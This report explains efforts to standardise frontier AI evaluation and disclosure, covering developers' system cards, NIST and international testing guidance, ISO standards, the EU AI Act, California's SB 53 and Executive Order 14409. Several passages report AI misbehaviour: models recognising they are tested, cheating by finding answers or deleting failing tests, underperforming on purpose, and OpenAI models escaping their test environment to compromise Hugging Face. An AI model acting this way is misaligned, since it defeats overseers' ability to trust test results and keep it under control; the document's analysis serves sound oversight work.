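# Standardised evaluation and disclosure for frontier AI: what a common benchmark regime would require

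## Terms, institutions and the steps from practice to rule

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test them before release, partly to learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and then publish the results. Each company chooses its own tests and runs them in its own way, so outsiders can rarely compare results across companies. Under a common benchmark regime, developers would run agreed tests by an agreed procedure, report the results in an agreed form and let someone independent check them. Governments and standards bodies have written parts of such a regime, and some laws already impose duties that depend on test results, but nobody has combined the parts.

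### Two reports on the same risk

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. Both cover cyber risk, meaning the danger that a model finds flaws in software and works out how to exploit them. Anthropic reported results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, and concluded that it had never released a model with stronger overall cyber capabilities. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its own safety policy. OpenAI says this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

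These conclusions don't show which model is more dangerous. Anthropic's compares a model with the company's earlier ones, while OpenAI's compares a model with the company's own definition. The test sets do overlap. OpenAI, for example, claimed 100% on ExploitBench at Astra's launch, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical reading of the announcement. But comparing even two scores on the same test is of little use unless the test conditions match.

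One condition is the software around the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that an earlier OpenAI model scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio noted that the model ran without Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% on the same test. The gap of about six points could come from the models or from the set-ups, and we cannot tell which from the two scores alone.

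The number of attempts can change a score by far more than six points. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chance of solving the task at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One company could then correctly report 20% and another 89% for the same model on the same task.

Safeguards are harder to match, because a model tested with safeguards "off" may still have some in place. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable with strict safeguards and Mythos with looser ones, and it chooses one for each test and states which it used. OpenAI ran its tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, but the model could still refuse requests as it had been trained to. SecureBio also tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which lacks both kinds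 of protection.

Both companies are open about the problem. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because its graders, datasets and policies keep changing. Anthropic takes most of its figures for competitors' models from the competitors' publications or from public leaderboards, so a single table can mix results from several set-ups.

### Basic terms

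An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can or will do, with a stated method and a reported result. "Benchmark" is a narrower term for a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to give different models comparable scores. Official usage varies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks in its guide *Best Practice* (2026), and acknowledges in a footnote that others would call this a benchmark.

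The harness is the software around the model during a test. It supplies prompts, tools and memory, and sets limits on attempts and spending. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. The document in which a developer publishes its tests and risk findings is usually titled "system card" or "model card". *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses "model report" for both.

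A threshold is a result that triggers a duty, such as strengthening safeguards or notifying a government. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, requires the company to protect the model even during internal use. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but below CB-2, with "some uncertainty".

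Another result in the same card shows how much judgement is involved in deciding whether a score meets a threshold. On Anthropic's test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range tied to the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared to have reached saturation, where the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. That may well be the right reading, but the company that built the model also chose the test, set the threshold and decided whether the result counted. This judgement matters more when a score becomes a compliance target, a result that a firm must reach, or stay below, to satisfy a rule.

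A held-out test keeps its questions hidden from developers so that they cannot train models on them. This guards against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, which Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. It contains 600 chemistry questions with both benign and harmful uses. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%.

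Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team also wanted to study uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Measuring uplift directly requires comparing people with and without the model, so accuracy on chemistry questions is only indirect evidence of it. How well the questions indicate uplift is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk it is said to measure. Results can also mislead if the model behaves differently when tested. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the limits of its findings on Astra's alignment.

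### Four things a regime could make common

A regime could standardise the tests, the procedure for running them, the format of the report, or the checking. Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the others.

Developers already share some tests. TakeOverBench chose the Virology Capabilities Test because, in the words of an Anthropic system card, it is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry association. Sharing the questions did not standardise the harness, as shown by the 54% that SecureBio reported with a qualification.

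A common procedure would fix prompts, tools, attempts, scoring and safeguards. The Network wants scoring to be the same for every model whatever the purpose of the evaluation, but it lets the purpose decide how strictly to standardise the way models produce their answers. Identical prompts make models easier to compare, but they can understate what a model can do if it needs a different prompt to do its best. This is a serious fault when the purpose is to find out how dangerous the model could be.

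A common report format helps readers see such choices if developers fill it in. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared recent reports with STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. All the reports were weaker on several items, including examples of the test material and detailed lists of elicitation conditions. Some omissions have good reasons. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency but would withhold hazardous datasets and jailbreak methods because publishing them invites misuse and contamination. Requiring developers to publish sample questions from every test would also compromise the held-out tests.

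Checking scores is a separate task from standardising them. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its September models in-house, and outside groups such as METR, a non-profit evaluator, contributed some. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the test. The card had shown wrong values for nineteen days, and a standard template would not have prevented this. An outside checker might catch an error of that kind, but its approval would not make the score comparable with one that another company obtained under different conditions.

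### From a laboratory's habit to published practice

Most testing of frontier models began as a practice that developers could change at will. OpenAI, for example, needed no one's permission to drop two of its older tests for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads), which it did because recent models had saturated them. At this step, "voluntary" means that the developer decides whether to test, how to test and what to publish.

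A habit becomes published practice when someone writes the method down and others adopt it, as with STREAM or the shared virology test. This places no new legal duty on the developer, but critics and customers can now compare the developer's report with the published method.

### Government guidance

In the United States, guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, and from its AI testing centre. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 (MeriTalk, *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, 2026) and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The newest name matches an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal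 usage. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports the order's effects at NASA. Documents from before autumn 2026 use the name CAISI for the same body.

The centre evaluates frontier models and writes guidelines. Its mandate includes helping industry develop "voluntary standards", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has been building a team to test AI systems since November 2023 and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models.

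All three jurisdictions belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator. In July 2026 it completed its first guide to best practice, which builds on a NIST draft and covers only automated tests. The guide is voluntary, but it has more weight than a company's own method because experts from ten governments agreed on it.

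### Technical standards

Committees write formal standards under fixed rules for drafting, comment and approval. Internationally, ISO and IEC, whose members represent countries, develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 under development, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

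Guidance feeds into this process. NIST runs a consortium in which one group writes "zero drafts" of testing standards for the private-sector bodies to take over and another prepares templates for documenting models and tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Singapore's regulators have gone further by proposing a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI (red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The proposed standard builds on a domestic testing kit that the Network's guide also cites. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents comparable results as one of the aims.

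Comparable results are some way off. ISO gives each project a stage number, from 00 for a preliminary idea to 60 for publication, and in mid-2026 most of the projects closest to language model testing were at early stages.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published, November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | 50, approval |
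| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of natural language processing systems | 30, committee draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | 20, early drafting |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality assessment of generative text systems | 20, early drafting |
| ISO/IEC 26200 | Evaluation, ethics and interoperability of large language models | 00, preliminary (January 2026) |

The published overview explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. It contains "requirements and guidance", but the requirements bind only organisations that choose to claim conformity. A standard stays voluntary until a contract or law refers to it.

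### Presumption of conformity and legal duty

European law has a formal way of making that reference. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard in support of a law. It then reviews the text and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. From then on the standard gives a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat a product that follows it as meeting the legal requirements it covers. A company may prove compliance by other means, but the legal requirements bind it either way.

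The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law on artificial intelligence, was EN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work on "high-risk" systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives AI in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The standard's scope does not include how to test a frontier model for cyber or biological risk. Draft standards on risk management and cybersecurity, which had reached public enquiry by May 2026, are also part of the high-risk programme.

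The standards are also late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, names the delay as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. CEN and CENELEC had already decided in October 2025 to skip the final formal vote on a draft whenever the enquiry went well. This speeds up publication, but comments from the enquiry, including known objections, wait for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the arrangement as exceptional and temporary.

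Frontier models come under a different part of the AI Act, where a code of practice partly fills the role that standards have elsewhere. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties in the Act apply to them either way. Anthropic now keeps a compliance framework for this code and for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but the ISO/IEC document on benchmarking generative AI is still an early draft, so for now developers work out for themselves much of what counts as valid and reproducible.

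## Government guidance on how to run an evaluation

Two voluntary guides contain the fullest official advice so far on making an evaluation valid and reproducible. NIST published the first, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), as a draft on 30 January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed the second, which draws heavily on the first, in July.

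NIST invited comments on its January draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, until 31 March. It does not appear to have issued a final version, under the same number or a new one, and the Network was still citing the draft in July. The two guides agree on most points, but this is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because NIST said in February that the preliminary consensus from the Network's San Diego meeting reflected many of its own centre's efforts, including this draft.

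### Scope, and when a benchmark is the wrong tool

Both guides deal with automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, often with a second language model as the judge. NIST writes for technical staff at any organisation that tests AI systems. Its draft covers plain language models and agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps. The Network writes for third-party evaluators who run existing tests and gives no advice on building new tests or interpreting results.

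NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose. It considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that a table in the draft separates the purposes that suit automated benchmarks from those that need other methods. The Network warns that once evaluators decide to automate grading, they tend to measure whatever a machine can mark. A multiple-choice virology test, for instance, can measure what a model knows but not whether its advice would rescue a failing experiment.

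The Network leaves six kinds of evaluation out of its guide:

- red-teaming and other tests of safeguards
- agentic evaluations, which test long tasks with tools
- expert assessments of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, a newer field

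These exclusions leave out much of the evidence that matters for dangerous capabilities. Exploiting a software flaw, for example, usually takes many steps and several tools, so a realistic test is agentic. The Network thinks many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to NIST's draft and other protocols for the rest.

### Defining the objective and choosing benchmarks

NIST's draft has nine practices in three stages. In the first stage, evaluators define their objective (Practice 1.1) and choose benchmarks that suit it (Practice 1.2). The objective determines which score matters. NIST notes that an assessment of a high-stakes risk may focus on a model's best or worst behaviour. A company choosing a customer-service model may care most about average accuracy, while a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know the best result a determined user could get.

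The Network asks evaluators to write down why they are running the test, what ability they want to measure and why the chosen benchmark measures it. Its example of a well-defined ability is answering graduate-level science questions. Because that definition is narrow, an evaluator could not claim from a high score that the model can do a scientist's job.

For each candidate benchmark, evaluators should then find out how its makers built and validated it, read some of the questions, and check whether the best models have saturated it. They should also consider contamination and whether the questions are numerous and varied enough to distinguish between models. The Network recommends including a baseline, such as human performance, because without one a reader can't tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. These checks make a bad choice easier to spot, but two careful evaluators could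 complete them all and still choose different benchmarks for the same risk.

### Designing and running the test

The second stage of NIST's draft has four practices: design the protocol (2.1), write the code (2.2), run the test and track the results (2.3), and debug the test (2.4). The protocol is the full set of procedures, from wording prompts to scoring answers. NIST bases the protocol's design on four principles: comparability, external validity (results that hold under real conditions), cost control and performance optimisation (NIST's term for elicitation).

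For agents, the protocol also includes the harness, with its limits on tokens (the units of text that a model processes), time and cost, and the rule for stopping an open-ended task. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises this part of the draft as thorough. These details matter for comparison because a larger budget can raise an agent's score even if the model stays the same.

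The Network's most specific advice is about elicitation. Evaluators who tune prompts until a model does well must not report its score on the questions they used for tuning, since they may have fitted the prompts to those questions. The Network therefore suggests dividing a benchmark into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and very large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning.

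The split protects against inflated scores but makes them less precise. If an evaluator keeps 50 of a benchmark's 200 questions for the final score, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 if all 200 counted. Many benchmarks have no ready-made split, so the Network tells evaluators to make their own and document it. Two evaluators who do this will probably report scores on different questions from the same benchmark. A common regime could avoid this by publishing one official split or by having an independent body keep the final set.

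Evaluators need to record several settings that can change a result without anyone noticing. A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how providers batch requests. Some providers may also run the same model with a shorter context (the amount of text it can take in at once) or in a compressed form that performs worse. The Network wants evaluators to report the provider, the reasoning effort and the state of the safeguards, and to keep full logs of what the model and any automated judge did.

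Debugging includes looking for cheating. A model may search for the answers online, delete a test that its code fails, or find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. The Network recommends cutting off internet access unless the task needs it, and reading transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs. Evaluators should also report any sign that the model recognised that it was being tested, though a model may recognise this without mentioning it.

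To detect a badly served model, the Network advises evaluators to run the exploratory set and compare the result with the developer's published score or other published results. This check has two weaknesses. An exploratory set of five questions can only produce scores in steps of 20 points, so it would reveal a broken model but not one that had lost a few points. And where the developer's score is the only one available, an outside evaluator relies on the developer's own claim to decide whether the test works.

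### Analysing and reporting the results

The third stage of NIST's draft covers statistical analysis (3.1), sharing details and data (3.2) and reporting qualified claims (3.3). The Network's guide has no matching stage, though it calls for error margins.

Under Practice 3.1, NIST separates two sources of variation in scores. A model may answer the same question differently on another try, and a different sample of questions might have produced a different score. Evaluators can estimate both, and NIST's *New Report* introduces a separate publication, NIST AI 800-3, on statistical models for doing so. NIST also cautions that the analysis may not account for the prompt format or the task environment. A developer can therefore publish a narrow margin of error that leaves out the effect of its harness, even though the harness may be the main reason its score differs from a competitor's.

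Practice 3.2 encourages evaluators to consider reporting results for individual questions as well as the total. NIST also lists releasing transcripts, but only as an "emerging" practice. It asked commenters which practices in the draft were established and which were still emerging, so the agency itself was unsure how much of the draft described standard practice.

Practice 3.3 covers the claims evaluators make about a score. An evaluator makes a qualified claim by reporting that a model answered 60% of a named question set correctly, with stated tools and a stated number of attempts. Claiming that the model "matches an expert" would require evidence of how experts perform and how well the questions represent their work.

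### Comments on the NIST draft

The most developed criticism came from Princeton University researchers, who had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They argue that NIST focuses too much on accuracy and should make reliability a separate objective.

Two agents with the same average score of 70% on ten tasks can differ in how consistently they solve each task. One might solve the same seven tasks every time. The other might have a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its chance of solving a given task five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A user can avoid giving the first agent the three tasks it fails, but can't avoid the second agent's failures this way because it could fail any of the ten.

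The researchers divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it handles changes such as a reworded request or a service that stops responding. Predictability is whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much harm its failures cause.

Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of Practice 2.1, which treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers ran each task five times. They also want evaluators to vary the wording and the environment, ask agents how confident they are, and report the worst outcomes alongside the average. They recommend that NIST treat transcripts as a precondition for evaluating an agent's safety. On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, transcripts showed what the accuracy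 scores had not, that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

The researchers found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. They call these findings preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but the case for repeated runs depends on the purpose of the test, not the size of the gap. A business needs an agent that works nearly every time, whereas an attacker who can try again may need only one success. For misuse risks, a model's best result over many attempts may therefore be more useful to a regulator than its consistency.

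The Box Commons, an organisation that supports independent credentials for AI agents, asked for guidance suited to certification. NIST names third-party evaluators among the draft's readers, but the draft does not discuss what changes when a result decides whether a product receives a certificate. The Box Commons argues that certification needs defined pass marks, independent evaluators, results that others can reproduce even under adversarial conditions, and a chain of custody (a record of who held the test materials and results at each point).

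The Box Commons would also have NIST advise on when to repeat a test, since a developer can update a model after its evaluation, and on how to explain results to readers such as insurers who may not understand confidence intervals. It also asked for "behavioural safety" to be a separate objective, covering for example whether an agent hands a user in crisis over to a person. The Box Commons has an interest in a market for credentials, and it asked only for a brief discussion of certification. But the gap it identified matters for any regime with compliance targets, because a certifier has to say yes or no even when a result is ambiguous, while an evaluator running an internal test can explain the ambiguity.

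Civil rights and civil society groups also supported the framework and sought to expand it in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

### The industry's version

Developers have written down some practices of their own through the Frontier Model Forum, the association that helped them share the virology test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, based on interviews and workshops with safety experts at member companies, contains six recommendations. Evaluators should:

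- consult experts in the risk they are testing
- test the whole product as well as the model inside it
- consider measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do
- use several wordings of a prompt, because small changes can alter the result
- test both ordinary use and deliberate attack
- publish part of a test set and keep the rest hidden

The brief is much shorter than the government guides and has nothing comparable on statistics or debugging, but it covers attacks on a model's safeguards, which the Network leaves out. NIST encourages reporting results for individual questions, while a held-out test depends on keeping its questions secret. The brief's last recommendation offers a way to reconcile these aims, because outsiders could judge the quality of the test from the published questions. This works only if those questions fairly represent the hidden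 ones, so ideally someone other than the developer would choose them.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift studies put the Forum's idea of marginal risk into practice. In January, NIST said it expected to write guidelines for further types of evaluation. On 24 November 2026, it published a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801), and invited comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the new federal term.

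In a typical uplift study, researchers give one group the model and another group only the usual resources, then compare how well each does the same task. The Network describes the baseline as the "status quo", such as an internet search, and refers evaluators to guidance on study design from RAND, a research organisation.

The choice of comparison group can determine the result. Suppose 50% of people with a model complete a laboratory task, compared with 40% of those with only internet access and 10% of those with neither. The uplift is 10 percentage points over the internet group and 40 over the group with neither. Both figures are correct, but the first better reflects what the model adds in practice, since most people who might misuse it already have the internet. The comparison group also becomes harder to define once people routinely use older AI models. If its members may use those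 models, the study measures what the new model adds to them, rather than the effect of AI as a whole.

The choice of participants also affects what a study tests. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, so a study of experienced virologists would not directly test it. Two developers could run careful uplift studies and still get results that nobody can compare, because one recruited students and the other specialists, or one gave participants a day and the other a month. A common regime would have to fix the participants' background, the time allowed, the comparison resources and the state of the model's safeguards.

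### Practices for training and internal testing

Guidance on testing a finished model does not cover harm that occurs during development. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* links the incident to renewed scrutiny of evaluation practices.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, the UK AI Security Institute argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reports that the institute's urgent priorities are technical practices and controls to close these gaps, which arise in the cycles of training and evaluation.

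The institute says it wants to develop the practices with companies rather than mandate requirements, and thinks they could later inform formal technical standards. There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary practices, since a rule that required an immature method could soon be out of date. The institute also depends on developers for early access to their models, and a confrontation might put that access at risk. But if the practices are voluntary, the public has no assurance that the least careful developer will follow them.

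Critics had a similar complaint about the British government's wider plans that month. AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they could not adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

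American agencies have also issued only voluntary advice. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent acts without instruction and undermines the controls on it during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps from watching for unexpected activity to notifying the government. Under the practices, developers should confirm that they have contained the problem before they let agents resume work. These practices make testing safer but do not directly affect whether two developers' scores are comparable.

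### Required benchmarks, pass marks and filing formats

Neither NIST AI 800-2 nor the Network's guide requires a particular benchmark, though NIST mentions AgentDojo and CVE-Bench, two security benchmarks for agents, and the Network points evaluators to software packages that contain many public tests. Neither guide sets a score that a model must reach or stay below, and the Network's guide could hardly do so because it excludes the interpretation of results. Both ask for extensive documentation but do not prescribe a form to file with a government. Reporting templates such as STREAM partly fill that gap. The Forum's brief is no more prescriptive on any of these points.

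NIST went further in July 2026 when it launched AITE, a separate testing programme. The agency supplies the datasets, scoring method and metrics, and withholds the test data. Developers who accept the rules can submit models and see how they compare with competitors, CDO Magazine reports. Participation is voluntary, and the programme starts with large vision language models, which work with images as well as text. AITE shows that a public agency can organise a shared held-out test. Extending the approach to biological or cyber risks would be harder, partly because the questions themselves could be dangerous.

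Weeks later, NIST took the opposite approach in a draft, NIST AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital choosing software has good reason to want a test that reflects its own patients and staff. But a regulator comparing frontier developers needs the same test for every company, because each adjustment to one company's circumstances makes its result harder to compare with another's.

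A law requiring developers to follow the NIST and Network guides would make them explain their choices of test, harness and scoring. Legislators or regulators would still have to decide which tests count, what result triggers a duty, and what a developer must file and with whom.

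## What laws require developers to report, and who checks it

The laws specify in some detail what developers must file and with whom, but leave the choice of tests almost entirely to developers. The European Union's and California's reporting duties were in force at the end of November 2026. New York's main duties begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. The US government has also built a classified test of cyber capability, which developers may decline to take.

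### Who has to report

Most of these rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act broadly follows the California model after amendments in 2026.

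A threshold based on training operations is convenient because developers can count them before anyone has tested the model. But the count measures only the size of the training run, and a newer model may do more with less computing power than an older one. The European Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, including benchmark results.

### The European model report

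Under the AI Act, the developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No European standard yet provides these for cyber or biological risk, so the EU's code of practice serves as a more detailed substitute for developers who sign it. In 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

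That chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. An appendix describes adequate model evaluations. For example, testers must elicit a model's capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and must guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

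The appendix sets standards for the quality of a test but does not specify which test to run, how many attempts to allow or what score is too high. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two companies can therefore both follow the appendix and produce results that cannot be compared.

The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the developer must give the EU AI Office by the time it releases the model. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The report must explain how the developer tested the model, what it found, which safeguards it chose and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also include any reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let officials judge for themselves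 how hard the questions were and how sound the grading was. Developers must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

Signatories publish only a summary of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may be the only body that can compare several companies' full reports, but the code only lists what each report must contain and sets no common format for the results.

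The code includes a Model Documentation Form, which mostly covers a model's design, training data, computing and energy use. Developers keep it up to date, give it to authorities on request and share parts of it with companies that build products on the model. The form standardises how developers describe the model far more than how they describe its tests.

The underlying duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

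### California and New York

California relies more on publication. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

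The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and material whose disclosure would endanger security. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

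A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including models the public may never see. The escape of OpenAI's models during testing in 2026 shows why a report at release is not enough. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

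| Document | What it covers | Recipient and timing | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Safety and Security Model Report | Tests, results, safeguards, remaining risk | AI Office, by release, with later updates | In force for signatories of the code |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Design, data, computing, energy use | Authorities on request; parts go to companies that build on the model | In force for signatories of the code |
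| California framework | Thresholds, methods of assessment, safeguards | Public, with a yearly review | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California transparency report | Summary of risk assessments and outsiders' part in them | Public, at or before release | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California internal-use summary | Catastrophic risk from the developer's own use | Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | In force since 1 January 2026 |
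| New York framework and reports | Broadly as in California | Public and a new state office; incidents within 72 hours | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois audit (SB 315) | Outside check on the developer | Every year from 2028 | First audits still to come |

None of the European, Californian or New York rules requires every developer to run a particular benchmark or use a set number of attempts. A developer can therefore comply fully and still publish scores that readers can't compare with a competitor's.

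The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a related weakness in OpenAI's blueprint for federal law. The blueprint lists obligations, but the most important ones, including comparable reports and third-party audits, depend on earlier steps that it doesn't state. Agreement on tests and conditions is plausibly one of those steps. Without it, a legislature can still get more disclosure, which is useful even when the figures can't be compared.

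### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government has tried a trigger based on what a model can do. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

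A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government also helps choose the partners. Because the partners get the model before the public does, the government's review may end well before public release.

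The order states that none of this should be interpreted as a mandatory licence or permit. An earlier draft set a 90-day review period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The shorter period limits the delay for developers but also limits how many long agentic tests the government can run, repeat and check.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model" and relies on existing funds. The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

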